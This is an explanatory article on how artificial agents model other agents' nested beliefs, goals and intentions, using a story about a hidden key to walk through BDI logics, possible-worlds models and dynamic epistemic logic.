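# How artificial agents represent, build and update beliefs, goals and intentions about other agents' attitudes

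## What nested attitudes are and why agents need them

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program or robot that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on it. Most surroundings contain other agents, human or artificial, whose actions depend on what they believe, want and intend. An agent that has to work with them, talk to them or keep something from them usually does better if it represents those states in some form. Psychologists call the human version of this ability theory of mind, and AI researchers have adopted the term. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) surveys the techniques and lists dialogue systems, tutoring programs, security systems and autonomous vehicles among the applications.

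Many useful models of other agents don't represent those agents' beliefs or goals. In fictitious play, a method from game theory, a player predicts an opponent's next move from how often the opponent has made each move before. This can work while the opponent keeps behaving as it has, but it doesn't help when the opponent has just seen something that will change what it does next. Representing what another agent believes is useful in cases like this.

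### Attitudes, nesting and order

An attitude is a belief, goal or intention that an agent holds. Ballim, Wilks and Barnden (1991), in *Belief Ascription, Metaphor, and Intensional Identification*, call these "propositional attitudes", a term from philosophy, but say they don't mean any particular philosophical theory by it. Likewise, when researchers say that a program believes a key is in a drawer, they mean roughly that it stores that proposition and reasons as if it were true.

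A simple notation makes nested attitudes easier to follow. B stands for "believes", G for "has the goal" and I for "intends", and the agent's name and the content of the attitude follow in parentheses. If "drawer" abbreviates "the key is in the drawer", then B(Ann, drawer) means that Ann believes the key is in the drawer, and G(Ann, drawer) means that she wants it to be there. The content of an intention is an action, as in I(Ann, open the drawer).

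The content of an attitude can also be another attitude, which makes it a nested attitude. For example, B(Ben, B(Ann, drawer)) means that Ben believes that Ann believes the key is in the drawer. An attitude of any type can contain an attitude of any other type. *An ascription-based approach to Speech Acts* (Lee and Wilks) gives the example of a dialogue system that thinks John intends to buy a car, B(System, I(John, buy the car)), and would like him to realise that the car is a wreck, G(System, B(John, wreck)).

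The order, or depth, of a nested attitude is the number of levels of attitude it contains. B(Ann, drawer) is first-order and B(Ben, B(Ann, drawer)) is second-order. Dissing and Bolander (2020) define the order of a belief recursively in *Implementing Theory of Mind on a Robot Using Dynamic Epistemic Logic*. A first-order belief is about the physical world, and an nth-order belief is about another agent's belief of order n−1.

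Researchers count the order of nested attitudes in different ways. A robot that answers "Where does Ann think the key is?" holds a belief about Ann's belief. That makes two attitudes, but psychologists and roboticists call the question first-order because they count only the people in the story and leave out the outside observer. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) instead uses order to mean the number of steps of recursive reasoning about a partner's behaviour, so an agent's "first-order belief" is its prediction of the partner's next action.

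### The key story

The following story closely resembles a test that psychologists give to children. Bolander (2014) worked out a version in formal logic in *Seeing is Believing*, with a chocolate bar instead of the key.

1. Ann and Ben are in a room. Ann puts a key in a drawer while Ben watches.
2. Ann leaves the room.
3. Ann stops outside and looks in through a window. Ben does not notice her.
4. Ben moves the key from the drawer to a shelf, and Ann sees him do it.

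Ben wants Ann to go on looking in the drawer.

After the first step, both believe the key is in the drawer, each believes that the other believes it, and so on without end, a state known as mutual belief. Every question about who thinks what has the same answer. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four people and a cake. If all four watch the cake's last move and know that the others watched, then even a question with four layers of "thinks" can be answered from that single event. The layers differ only when people see different things or are wrong about who has seen what, and both have happened by the end of the key story.

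| Order | Attitude | In words | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | B(Ann, shelf) | Ann believes the key is on the shelf | Yes |
| First | B(Ben, shelf) | Ben believes the key is on the shelf | Yes |
| Second | B(Ann, B(Ben, shelf)) | Ann believes that Ben believes it is on the shelf | Yes |
| Second | B(Ben, B(Ann, drawer)) | Ben believes that Ann believes it is in the drawer | No |
| Third | B(Ann, B(Ben, B(Ann, drawer))) | Ann believes that Ben believes that she believes it is in the drawer | Yes |
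| Third | B(Ben, B(Ann, B(Ben, drawer))) | Ben believes that Ann believes that he believes it is in the drawer | No |

The most important row is Ann's third-order belief, where she correctly believes that Ben is mistaken about her. Ben is right about the key but wrong about Ann at every level above that.

If the story had no window, Ann would still believe the key was in the drawer, and Ben would be right that she believed it. That version is essentially the Sally-Anne task, the standard first-order test, which children under four generally fail. In both versions, Ben has seen the same things, has the same beliefs and will act in the same way. With the window, Ann's glance makes his belief about her false, and he has no way to know it.

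Ben wants Ann to act in a certain way, but her action depends on what she believes, so he also has the second-order goal G(Ben, B(Ann, drawer)). Deception usually takes this form. *AVCORP* (2026), which deals with detecting deception between agents, says that a deceiver models the target's beliefs and so operates one order above the target. Ben thinks he is one order above Ann, but she is in fact one order above him, which gives her more options. Her first-order belief is enough for her to walk to the shelf and take the key. Her third-order belief lets her mislead Ben as well, for example by rummaging in the drawer for him to see and coming back for the key later. She would have no reason to pretend unless she believed that Ben believed she was fooled.

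### What goes wrong when an agent stops too early

Three questions about the story show the difference between orders. The first is where the key is, and the answer is on the shelf. The second is where Ann will look for it, and the answer is also on the shelf, if she wants it and is not pretending. The third is where Ben thinks Ann will look, and the answer is in the drawer. A program that tracks only the key, or only the key and Ann's belief about it, will wrongly answer "on the shelf" to the third question.

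Arslan, Taatgen and Verbrugge (2017), in *Five-Year-Olds' Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks*, faced this ambiguity when testing children. In their story, Murat puts chocolate in a drawer and leaves. His sister Ayla moves it to a toy box, and Murat sees her through a window without Ayla noticing. A child who says that Ayla expects Murat to look in the toy box might be reporting where the chocolate is or what Murat believes. The experimenters therefore used a version in which the children's mother later moves the chocolate to a TV stand while both are away. In this version, "TV stand" matches the real location, "toy box" matches Murat's belief, and "drawer" is correct. Of the answers from 72 five- and six-year-olds, 17% were correct. Among the wrong answers, 65% matched Murat's belief and 29% matched the real location. Most of these children could evidently take another person's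 point of view but failed to work out what one person thinks another believes.

Machines often have practical reasons to track people's beliefs that don't involve deception. Dissing and Bolander imagine a service robot in an office. It should speak up when an employee is searching for something that the robot knows someone has moved, but it becomes a nuisance if it keeps announcing the location of things people can already find. Their humanoid robot handles a small version of this. When a person says they have come to pick up an object, the robot checks whether the object is somewhere the person does not believe it to be, and speaks only if the check succeeds. As written, the check also succeeds if the person has no idea where the object is, which seems like the right behaviour anyway. In 25 trials with pairs of people who had never met the robot, it worked out the participants' false beliefs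 correctly every time once it had detected the right events, although in most trials somebody had to repeat an action that the cameras had missed.

That check needs only first-order beliefs, so it would miss the false beliefs in a second test. Three people moved a cube between boxes while entering and leaving the room. Two of them, A and B, ended up with a correct belief about where the cube was, but each falsely believed that the other was wrong. Dissing and Bolander's robot represented this correctly and could answer questions about it. A robot that looked only for mistakes about the cube would find none, and could not foresee that A might try to correct B.

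Agents need some nesting, but that is a poor argument for giving them unlimited nesting. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* stops at second order, partly because experiments suggest that people typically do. It argues that partners coordinate best when their orders differ by one, so reasoning more deeply than one's partner can follow does not help. Albrecht and Stone report simulations of repeated rock-paper-scissors and of negotiation in which levels of reasoning beyond the second brought no significant benefit. These results come from particular games and agents, however, and Ann's pretence at the drawer already rests on a third-order belief.

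### Beliefs about an agent and beliefs of an agent

Suppose Ben keeps everything he knows about Ann in one file, including "Ann is out of the room", "Ann is tall" and "the key is in the drawer". The first two are Ben's beliefs about Ann. The third is a belief that he ascribes to Ann but thinks is false. If the file does not mark the difference, Ben will believe both that the key is in the drawer and that it is not.

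In the running example of *Beliefs, Points of View, and Multiple Environments* (Wilks and Bien, 1983), a system keeps a record on a man called Frank, divided by a line. The system's own beliefs about Frank go below the line, for instance that he is an alcoholic, and the beliefs it attributes to him go above it, for instance that he is merely a social drinker. The two halves can contradict each other without any fault in the system, because Frank may be wrong about himself. Some items belong in both halves. If Frank dislikes someone, he normally also believes that he does, so Wilks and Bien add an inference rule that copies such conscious attitudes across the line.

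It is useful for an agent to ascribe beliefs it does not share, even in honest conversation. Wilks and Bien borrow an example from the philosopher Keith Donnellan. A man at a party wants to know the name of a woman holding a glass of clear liquid with an olive in it. He knows she never drinks alcohol, but he expects the person next to him not to know this, so he asks who the lady with the martini is. He picks a description he believes is false because it fits what he thinks his hearer believes, and he learns her name.

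Both halves of the file are beliefs of whoever keeps it. Ballim and colleagues state this as a principle of their program ViewGen, in which every belief is ultimately the system's own, including its beliefs about what John believes about cars. Nobody has direct access to another mind, so an ascribed attitude is always a conclusion that somebody has drawn, and it can be wrong. Ben's ascription is correct if Ann believes the key is in the drawer, whether or not it is there. In the version without the window, he correctly ascribes a false belief to her, but in the version with the window, she does not have the false belief he ascribes to her.

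### The dialogue about Frank

Wilks and Bien open their paper with a short conversation in which what a system should say depends on the difference between whether Frank dislikes it and whether the user thinks he does. The user says that Frank is probably coming tomorrow, and the system answers that perhaps it should leave. Asked why, it explains, "Coming from you that is a warning." The user then asks whether Frank dislikes the system. It replies that it does not know, but that the user thinks he does, and that this is what matters now.

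The system can offer to leave because Frank dislikes it, and later say that it knows of no such dislike, without contradicting itself, because the two replies draw on different viewpoints. A viewpoint is the set of propositions that a system takes an agent to believe, and it can be nested inside another agent's viewpoint. When the system offers to leave, it is using its view of the user's view of Frank's view of the system, in which Frank dislikes it. Someone who believes this and announces Frank's arrival is plausibly giving a warning, so the system applies a common-sense rule about avoiding people who dislike you. For the later question, the system drops the user's layer and uses its own view of Frank's view of itself. It has no information there about Frank disliking it, so it truthfully says that it does not know.

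In the notation, the system holds B(User, Frank dislikes System), a belief it ascribes to the user, but does not hold "Frank dislikes System" as its own belief. A program with a single pool of facts about Frank could not produce both replies. If the pool included the dislike, the program would have to answer yes to the later question, and if it didn't, the program would have no reason to offer to leave. Wilks and Bien were still programming this design, so the dialogue is an argument about what a system needs, not output from a working program.

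### What any model has to do

Any program that reasons about nested attitudes has to represent, ascribe and revise them. Representing them means storing Ben's belief that the key is on the shelf, B(Ben, shelf), separately from his belief that Ann thinks it is in the drawer, B(Ben, B(Ann, drawer)), so that the second does not alter the first. Ascribing them means inferring an attitude from evidence. Ben saw Ann put the key in the drawer and has no evidence that she has seen it moved since, so he ascribes to her the belief that it is still there. Often there is less evidence than this, and programs fall back on default ascription, which assumes that another agent shares one's own belief unless there is evidence to the contrary.

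A single event can change some of the nested beliefs in the table and leave others as they were, so a program has to work out which ones to revise. Suppose Ben looks up while moving the key and sees Ann at the window. His second-order belief changes at once to B(Ben, B(Ann, shelf)). Ann's third-order belief should change only if she notices that he has seen her. If she doesn't, she will go on believing, now mistakenly, that he thinks she is fooled.

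Designers can also choose when a program works out nested attitudes. In precomputed nesting, the program works them out and stores them before they are needed, usually to a fixed depth. To answer a question about what Ben thinks Ann believes, it then looks up the stored answer.

In on-demand nesting, also called lazy construction, a program constructs a nested attitude only when a plan, an utterance or a question requires it. The program derives the attitude from simpler stored beliefs and may discard it afterwards.

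Wilks and Bien favour constructing nested beliefs only when they are needed. They ask readers whether they already know what Reagan thinks Begin thinks of Gaddafi, or would have to work it out. Most people would presumably have to work it out, which is some evidence about people but little evidence about what a program should do when it has only two agents and one key to keep track of. Lee and Wilks offer an argument more relevant to programs, that nobody can tell which of another agent's beliefs will matter to a plan until the plan is being built, so a program that ascribes beliefs in advance has to guess which ones it will need.

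## How beliefs, goals and intentions differ

Suppose that, in the version of the key story without the window, Ben has recorded "the key is in the drawer" and "Ann has the key" as the contents of two of Ann's attitudes. If both are beliefs, Ann is confused about where the key is. If the first is a belief and the second is a goal, she will go to the drawer. A program therefore has to store each attitude's type along with its content. It also has to update the types differently, because an event that ends a belief can leave a goal unchanged.

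### What each attitude is in a program

The ViewGen program originally modelled only beliefs. Lee and Wilks extended it to goals and intentions. In their version, each environment (the box in which the program keeps a set of attitudes) has one label for the agent who holds them and another for their type. The content of both beliefs and goals is a proposition, which the agent either takes to be true or wants to be true at some future point. An intention instead consists of connected planning actions that form the plan the agent means to follow to reach its goals. Ann's goal is "Ann has the key", while her intention is to cross the room, open the drawer and take the key out.

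The difference matters in Lee and Wilks's car-buying example. If the system believed only that John had the goal of owning a car, it could predict very little, because he might buy this one, buy another, or do nothing for a year. From his intention, the system can infer which car he has chosen and what he will do next, so it has a reason to speak now.

Most of this work starts from the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of intention. As *BDI Logics* (Meyer, Broersen and Herzig, 2015) summarises it, desires merely influence what an agent does, while intentions control it. Agents need intentions because they don't have time to work out the best plan at every moment. An agent therefore tends not to reconsider an intention, and uses it to narrow down what to think about next. Someone who intends to speak in Amsterdam tomorrow may look up trains, but once she has decided to drive there, the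 timetable no longer matters. An observer can then stop considering the trains too.

### Cohen and Levesque's definition

Bratman argued that intentions cannot be reduced to beliefs and desires. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, nevertheless define intention in terms of simpler concepts, starting with belief, time, action and a kind of preference. In this sense of preference, an agent can prefer only courses of events that it believes possible.

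The definition has three steps, given here in the slightly simplified form that Meyer and colleagues use. Let k stand for "Ann has the key".

1. Ann has an achievement goal that k if she prefers that k eventually be true and believes that k is false now: Pref(Ann, eventually k) and B(Ann, not k).
2. She has a persistent goal that k if she has this achievement goal and will keep it until she either believes that k is true or believes that k will never be true: until B(Ann, k) or B(Ann, never k).
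3. She intends that k if she has this persistent goal and also believes that she will at some point do something after which k is true.

The second step adds commitment. A passing wish for the key would satisfy the first step, but Ann could drop it for no reason. The third step is meant to separate what she plans to do from what she is waiting for. For example, she may have a persistent goal that the sun come up, but she doesn't expect to make it rise. Taken literally, though, the simplified wording only requires her to believe that the sun will be up after something she does, so even an unrelated action before dawn, such as brushing her teeth, would satisfy it.

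The original definitions are stricter and treat intending an action separately from intending an outcome. In the version given in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (Creel, Menzel and Ioerger, 2007), to intend an action is to have a persistent goal of having done it immediately after believing that one was about to do it. A similar condition applies to outcomes, and this rules out accidents. If Ann trips over the drawer and the key falls into her bag, she has the key but has not done what she intended.

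In the key story, Ben's main goal is for Ann to believe the key is in the drawer, and he thinks she already does. He therefore wants to keep something true, which researchers call a maintenance goal. Deception often has this form, since the easiest way to deceive someone is to preserve a false belief they already hold. The first step covers achievement goals but not maintenance goals, so a program that uses the three steps would need a separate definition for maintenance goals.

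The computer scientist Munindar Singh found other difficulties in 1992, and Creel and colleagues try to resolve three of them. One is that an agent cannot intend to do the same thing twice in a row. An agent who has just knocked on a door believes that she has knocked, so having knocked can no longer be an achievement goal. To solve this, they attach an expected outcome to every intended action. A lumberjack can intend each stroke of the axe because each is expected to cut deeper than the last.

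An agent that must know every step in advance also cannot pursue two intentions at once and work out along the way how to fit them together. Creel and colleagues therefore distinguish a weak intention, a commitment without a full plan, from a strong one, where the agent has a plan and believes she is carrying it out.

Singh's remaining objection is that, under certain assumptions, a persistent goal must eventually be achieved even if the agent never acts on it. An agent can drop such a goal only once she believes it is achieved or impossible, and the theory assumes that she will eventually drop it. If she never comes to believe it is impossible, and is always right when she believes it is achieved, then it must at some point be achieved. Creel and colleagues add the assumption that agents do not put off acting forever. All these repairs keep the basic idea that an intention is a goal with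 conditions on giving it up.

### Rao and Georgeff's three relations

Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, follow Bratman more closely and treat intention as a basic attitude alongside belief and desire (hence "BDI"). Desires can conflict, so their logic uses goals, which are chosen desires that are consistent with one another and that the agent believes it can achieve.

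Each attitude has its own accessibility relation, which picks out a set of possible worlds, or ways things might be. An agent believes a proposition if it is true in all her belief worlds, has it as a goal if it is true in all her goal worlds, and intends it if it is true in all her intention worlds.

Each world is a tree with a single past and a branching future. The branches are the courses of events still open to the agent. An agent who is unsure of the facts has several belief worlds. If Ann doesn't know whether the key is in the drawer or on the shelf, she has at least two, and in each of them she opens the drawer on one branch and walks to the shelf on another. Rao and Georgeff compare this to a decision tree, where chance settles some of the forks and the decision-maker settles the others.

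They then link the three sets. Each belief world must have a goal world that is the same tree, possibly with some branches removed, and each goal world must have an intention world related to it in the same way. Ann's belief world might include branches where she takes the key, asks Ben for it, or leaves without it. The matching goal world keeps only the branches where she gets the key, and the intention world keeps only the one where she takes it herself.

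It follows that if Ann intends to leave herself a way of getting the key, she also has that as a goal and believes such a way exists. She doesn't have to believe she will succeed. This requirement is weaker than the third step of Cohen and Levesque's definition, and it seems more realistic for somebody about to try a stiff lock. Under a further rule, an agent who intends to do a single basic action now will try to do it, but whether the attempt works depends on the world.

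### The side-effect problem

A patient intends to have a tooth filled and is certain that it will hurt, but she does not intend the pain. She would be delighted if an injection made the filling painless, whereas a painless procedure that left the tooth unfilled would be a failure. A theory of intention should distinguish the effect she intends from the one she only expects, but it is surprisingly easy to write a theory that doesn't.

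The problem arises for Cohen and Levesque because the patient's preferred courses of events are all ones she believes possible. She prefers courses in which the tooth gets filled, and every such course that she believes possible includes pain. Pain therefore occurs in all the courses she prefers, so by the first step she has pain as an achievement goal.

The second step usually prevents the pain from counting as intended. She may later hear about the injection and stop believing that fillings hurt. She would then lose the goal of being in pain without having felt the pain or concluded that she never will, so the goal was not persistent and she never intended the pain. Rao and Georgeff object that this works only if her belief might change. If she will always believe that fillings hurt, her goal of being in pain lasts as long as her goal of having the tooth filled, and the definition counts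 the pain as intended when she has the filling. This objection is serious because how firmly she expects the pain should not affect whether she intends it.

In Rao and Georgeff's own solution, every belief world must have a matching goal world, but some goal worlds may match no belief world. Suppose the patient has one belief world, in which she can either stay at home or have a painful filling. One goal world is this belief world without the branch where she stays at home. In a second goal world, she has a painless filling, which she believes will not happen. The tooth gets filled in both goal worlds, so the filling is a goal. Pain occurs in only one, so it is not a goal, however certain she is that it will come. The same construction works for intentions. She can still use her belief about the pain when she plans, for instance by taking a strong painkiller with her.

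The logic allows the second goal world but doesn't require it. The patient can therefore expect the pain without intending it, but the logic doesn't determine which of the outcomes she expects she does intend, so a designer has to decide. Rao and Georgeff's agents also intend every logical truth and everything that follows logically from what they intend. The patient therefore intends that either her tooth be filled or it rain in Peru, and she intends that one plus one be two. Creel and colleagues say that some of the side-effect problem remains in Cohen and Levesque's theory and in their own revision of it. Both theories also have the wider problem that agents believe all the logical consequences of their beliefs.

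The problem matters for modelling others because foreseeing an effect and intending it can look the same to an observer. A tidy Ben might move the key to the shelf because keys are kept there. Like the scheming Ben, he expects Ann to look in the wrong place, and he makes the same movements. A program that treated every expected effect as intended would wrongly classify his action as deception. But the two Bens would behave differently if circumstances changed. If Ann came back and opened the drawer, the tidy Ben would tell her where the key was. If the shelf were full, the scheming Ben would look for another hiding place, while the tidy Ben might leave the key where it was.

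### What makes each attitude change

| Attitude | Content | What normally changes it | In the key story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | A proposition the agent takes to be true | Evidence | Ann sees Ben move the key and stops believing it is in the drawer |
| Goal | A proposition the agent wants to be true | Success, or a belief that success is impossible | Ann stops trying to get the key once she has it |
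| Intention | A plan, or the actions in it | Completing the plan, losing the goal behind it, or finding that the plan will fail | Ann gives up her plan to take the key from the drawer once she sees it leave the drawer |

In the version with the window, Ann's glance changes her belief and ruins her plan, but she wants the key as much as before. If Ben looks up and sees her, he has to make the same distinctions in his model of her. He should stop believing that she intends to take the key from the drawer, but still believe that she wants it. If he deleted the goal from his model along with the intention, he would conclude that the key was safe.

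ViewGen separates goals from intentions in a similar way. After the system tells John that the car is a wreck, it drops the intention to inform him, because it has carried out that action. It keeps the goal that he believe the car is a wreck, because he may not have believed what he heard. If he didn't, the goal can prompt another attempt, perhaps by showing him the rust.

How easily an intention gives way depends on the agent. Rao and Georgeff describe three degrees of commitment:

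- A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until she believes she has achieved it.
- A single-minded agent also drops it when she no longer believes it is possible.
- An open-minded agent drops it when it is no longer one of her goals.

If Ann opens the drawer and finds it empty, she would keep searching it under blind commitment but could stop under single-minded commitment. If someone offers her a spare key before she reaches the drawer, she can turn back only under open-minded commitment.

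This affects whether the system's warning to John can work. If he is single-minded about buying the car, a warning that it is a wreck gives him no reason to stop, because he can still buy it. Cohen and Levesque's persistent goal has the same consequence. The warning works only if his intention depends on something else, such as wanting a car that runs. Bratman's conditions cover this, since an agent may also abandon an intention that served another intention he has given up. Cohen and Levesque allow for it too, by letting an agent hold an intention relative to other goals and beliefs. Rao and Georgeff suggest a mixed strategy, in which an agent is open-minded about ends but single-minded about the means he has chosen. To predict what a warning will do, a program needs to represent which of John's intentions are means and what ends they serve.

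Intentions also have to be consistent with each other. Leask's thesis *GROVE*, on how BDI agents revise their intentions, treats consistency with beliefs and consistency among intentions as separate reasons for revision. John might drop his plan to buy the car because he learns that it is a wreck. He might also drop it without learning anything new about the car, because he decides to spend the money on a holiday.

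Goals and intentions are also harder to guess than beliefs. Lee and Wilks don't let ViewGen assume that other agents share its goals and intentions, partly because agents drop these once they have achieved them. Ben can reasonably suppose that Ann shares his belief that the key opens the door, but not that she shares his goal of keeping her away from it.

### Mixing the types

Useful nested attitudes often combine different types. In the car-buying example, the system uses its belief about John's intention to predict what will happen if nobody intervenes, and its own belief that the car is a wreck gives it a reason to intervene. It can't change John's intention directly, but it can say something that changes a belief the intention depends on, so it has a goal about his belief, G(System, B(John, wreck)).

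Ben's goal in the key story has the same form, G(Ben, B(Ann, drawer)). The system is informing John because it believes what it wants him to believe, whereas Ben is deceiving Ann because he wants her to believe something he thinks is false. To tell honest speakers from liars, a program therefore has to compare a speaker's goals about other people's beliefs with the speaker's own beliefs. If the system also thinks John believes the car is sound, B(System, B(John, not wreck)), it is correcting him as well as informing him.

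If Ann comes to believe that Ben is trying to fool her, B(Ann, G(Ben, B(Ann, drawer))), she has a belief about a goal about a belief. She can then work out that anything Ben says about the drawer is suspect.

In 1957 the philosopher Paul Grice argued that a speaker who means something intends to produce a response in the hearer, such as a belief, and intends the hearer's recognition of that intention to help produce it. Ben could deceive Ann into believing the key is in the drawer by leaving the drawer slightly open with a key ring showing, but this works only if she doesn't realise that he arranged it for her. If he instead says "The key is in the drawer," he needs her to see that he wants her to believe it, since otherwise she might think he was rehearsing a play. His goal is then G(Ben, B(Ann, G(Ben, B(Ann, drawer)))), a fourth-order attitude. A liar wants the hearer to recognise that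 he wants her to believe what he says, but not that he doesn't believe it himself.

Lee and Wilks's system can inform a hearer without this fourth-order goal. The speaker only needs to believe the proposition and want the hearer to believe it. After speaking, it assumes that the hearer has recognised both attitudes, whereas Grice made this recognition part of what the speaker intends. Their approach is probably enough for "the car is a wreck", but it would be less adequate for hints, where a speaker has to decide how much of the intention to reveal.

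An intention can also depend on a belief about someone else's intention. Ben might plan to guard the shelf as long as he believes Ann intends to take the key, and give up once he thinks she has gone home. Cohen and Levesque use this kind of dependence in a preliminary account of commitments between people. But Creel (2005), in an earlier thesis also called *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, points out that they meant their theory as a specification for building agents, not as a way for agents to reason about each other. Rao and Georgeff's 1991 logic has only one agent. Adding agents' names to the attitudes makes it possible to write down what Ben believes Ann intends, but doesn't give Ben a way to find out what she intends.

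### Attitudes about one's own attitudes

Some nested attitudes add no information. The standard logic of belief assumes introspection, which means that an agent who believes something believes that she believes it, and an agent who doesn't believe it believes that she doesn't. B(Ann, drawer) therefore implies B(Ann, B(Ann, drawer)). The reverse also holds if Ann's beliefs are consistent, because if she didn't believe the key was in the drawer, she would believe that she didn't, and couldn't also believe that she did. The two formulas are true in the same cases, so a program can store the shorter one.

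Rao and Georgeff have similar rules for the other attitudes. An agent who has a goal believes that she has it, and an agent who intends something believes that she intends it and has the goal of intending it. They mention that these rules could be made to run in both directions, which would reduce many mixed attitudes to simple ones. This seems harmless for beliefs about one's own goals, but less plausible for goals about one's own intentions, since a smoker can want to be committed to giving up without being committed yet.

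Wanting to believe something can't be simplified in this way. If Ann is worried about the key, she may have the goal G(Ann, B(Ann, drawer)), which differs both from believing that the key is in the drawer and from wanting it to be there. A false assurance from Ben would satisfy this goal if she believed it, whereas G(Ann, drawer) is satisfied only if the key is in the drawer. More often, people want to find out, meaning that they want a true belief, whichever one it is. With that goal, Ann would look in the drawer even if she had no use for the key. A program that simplifies attitudes by deleting repeated names can safely shorten "Ann believes that Ann believes", but it has to leave "Ann wants Ann to believe" as it is.

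Even the safe deletion assumes that people know their own attitudes, so like Wilks and Bien's copying rule for Frank, it works only for conscious attitudes. If Frank resents his brother without realising it, "Frank resents his brother" is true, but "Frank believes that he resents his brother" is false. A program needs to store the two separately to predict both what Frank will do and what he will say about it.

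## Possible-worlds models of nested belief

The table of beliefs in the key story has two rows for each order, one starting with Ann and one starting with Ben, and it could go on forever. With a third person in the room, the number of rows would double with each order. A program that stored nested beliefs one at a time would have to stop at some order. A program that uses possible worlds instead stores the situations the agents might think they are in, and works out beliefs of any order from those.

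Rao and Georgeff's logic of intention also uses possible worlds, but philosophers first developed the approach for knowledge and belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* credits Georg Henrik von Wright with starting the formal study of these attitudes in 1951, and Jaakko Hintikka with extending it in his 1962 book *Knowledge and Belief*. Hintikka's idea was roughly that believing something means ruling out the situations in which it is false. The remaining situations can still differ on anything the agent has no opinion about. For example, Ann's might differ on what Ben had for breakfast.

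Logicians make this precise with a Kripke model, named after the philosopher Saul Kripke. It has three parts:

- a set of worlds, one of which is the actual world
- a list of the basic facts that are true in each world
- an accessibility relation for each agent, which is easiest to picture as arrows from each world to the worlds that the agent considers possible there

An agent believes a proposition in a world if the proposition is true in every world her arrows lead to from there. In symbols, B(a, p) is true at w if p is true at every v such that w →ₐ v. If p is itself a belief, the same rule determines whether p is true at v, so nested beliefs require no additions to the model.

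### The KD45 conditions

Almost any pattern of arrows gives a Kripke model, including patterns that make no sense as beliefs. The usual logic of belief, KD45, is named after its four conditions, K, D, 4 and 5. The last three restrict the arrows, and 4 and 5 are the conditions for positive and negative introspection.

| Condition | In symbols | In words | Arrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | If B(a, p → q) and B(a, p), then B(a, q) | Agents draw the conclusions that follow from their beliefs | No restriction |
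| D | Not both B(a, p) and B(a, not p) | Beliefs are consistent | Every world has at least one arrow for a |
| 4 | If B(a, p), then B(a, B(a, p)) | Agents believe that they believe what they do | If w leads to v and v leads to u, then w leads to u |
| 5 | If not B(a, p), then B(a, not B(a, p)) | Agents believe that they lack the beliefs they lack | If w leads to v and to u, then v leads to u |

KD45 does not require beliefs to be true. Such a requirement would put an arrow from every world to itself, so agents could never rule out the world they were in. This condition suits knowledge, but it would make Ben's mistake about Ann impossible.

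Researchers still use KD45 to check new methods. *Mind the Perspective* (Lei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that helps language models answer questions about stories by constructing each character's perspective in turn. If the method starts from Ann's perspective and constructs her perspective again, the result is the same. Lei and colleagues use this property to show that the method satisfies KD45.

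### The key story in three worlds

At the end of the key story, the version with the window, three worlds are enough.

| World | Where the key is | What Ann has seen | Ann's arrow | Ben's arrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w0 (actual) | Shelf | She saw Ben move it | to w0 | to w1 |
| w1 | Shelf | Ben moved it and she didn't see | to w2 | to w1 |
| w2 | Drawer | Nobody has moved it | to w2 | to w2 |

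Ann is right about everything in w0, so her arrow points back to w0. Ben thinks she missed the move, so his arrow from w0 points to w1. In w1, Ann believes that nothing has happened, so her arrow points to w2. Bolander's model for the chocolate bar has the same form.

We can check whether Ann has the third-order belief B(Ann, B(Ben, B(Ann, drawer))) by starting at w0 and following one arrow for each name, from the outside in. Ann's arrow leads back to w0, Ben's leads from w0 to w1, and Ann's leads from w1 to w2. The key is in the drawer at w2, so Ann has the belief.

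In this model, each agent has exactly one arrow from each world, so any question about nested beliefs, such as where Ann thinks Ben thinks the key is, can be answered by following a single path. Getting from w0 to w2 requires following one of Ben's arrows and, later, one of Ann's. The answer is therefore "in the drawer" if Ben's name comes anywhere before Ann's in the chain of names, and "on the shelf" otherwise. The same rule holds at every order of belief, so three worlds and six arrows determine every row of the endless table.

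Arrows from one world to several represent uncertainty. Suppose Ben heard a noise outside and isn't sure whether Ann is watching. He then has arrows from each of w0 and w1 to both worlds. He still believes the key is on the shelf, because it is there in both worlds. But he doesn't believe that Ann thinks it is in the drawer, because she doesn't think that in w0, or that she thinks it is on the shelf, because she doesn't think that in w1. The arrows don't show how likely he considers each possibility, which requires a probabilistic model.

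Following arrows in a model takes little computation. Proving things from a list of axioms about belief is much harder, because the conclusion has to hold in every model that fits the axioms. Taylor (2018), in *Generating efficient belief models for task-oriented dialogues*, formalised a task in which one person guides another along a route when their maps differ slightly. All the desired conclusions followed from the axioms, but tracking a whole dialogue with a theorem prover took too much computation to be practical.

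### Updating the model when something happens

The three-world model describes a single moment. To get there from the beginning of the story, a program needs a way to update its model. Dynamic epistemic logic studies such updates, and its central method comes from Baltag, Moss and Solecki (1999), in *The Logic of Public Announcements, Common Knowledge, and Private Suspicions*. They noticed that agents can be unsure or wrong about what is happening, just as they can be about how things are. An event can therefore be modelled in the same way as a situation, with possible events in place of worlds and arrows between them for each agent. Each event has a precondition, which must be true for it to occur.

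The update combines the two models:

1. Pair each world with each event whose precondition is true there. Every pair is a world of the new model.
2. Draw an arrow for an agent from (w, e) to (v, f) if she has an arrow from w to v and an arrow from e to f.
3. Give each pair the facts of its old world, with any changes that the event makes.

Baltag and colleagues covered only events that change beliefs but not facts, although they expected the method to extend to other events. Bolander uses a later version in which an event can also change facts, as Ben's move does.

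Just before the move, a single world u is enough if we leave out who can see whom. In u, the key is in the drawer, and both agents have an arrow from u to itself, so they mutually believe that the key is there. The model of the move, which Ann secretly watches, then has three possible events.

| Event | What happens | Ann's arrow | Ben's arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| e0 (actual) | Ben moves the key and Ann sees it | to e0 | to e1 |
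| e1 | Ben moves the key and Ann doesn't see it | to e2 | to e1 |
| e2 | Nothing | to e2 | to e2 |

Pairing u with these events gives w0 = (u, e0), w1 = (u, e1) and w2 = (u, e2). Ben has an arrow from w0 to w1, for example, because he has one from u to itself and one from e0 to e1.

This is correct but a little disappointing, because the event model already has the same structure as the answer. Whoever wrote it had to work out that Ben would think that Ann thought nothing had happened, which the program was supposed to work out itself. Event models can also be hard to write. Baltag and colleagues say that their model of an announcement that an outsider openly suspects was the last of several versions.

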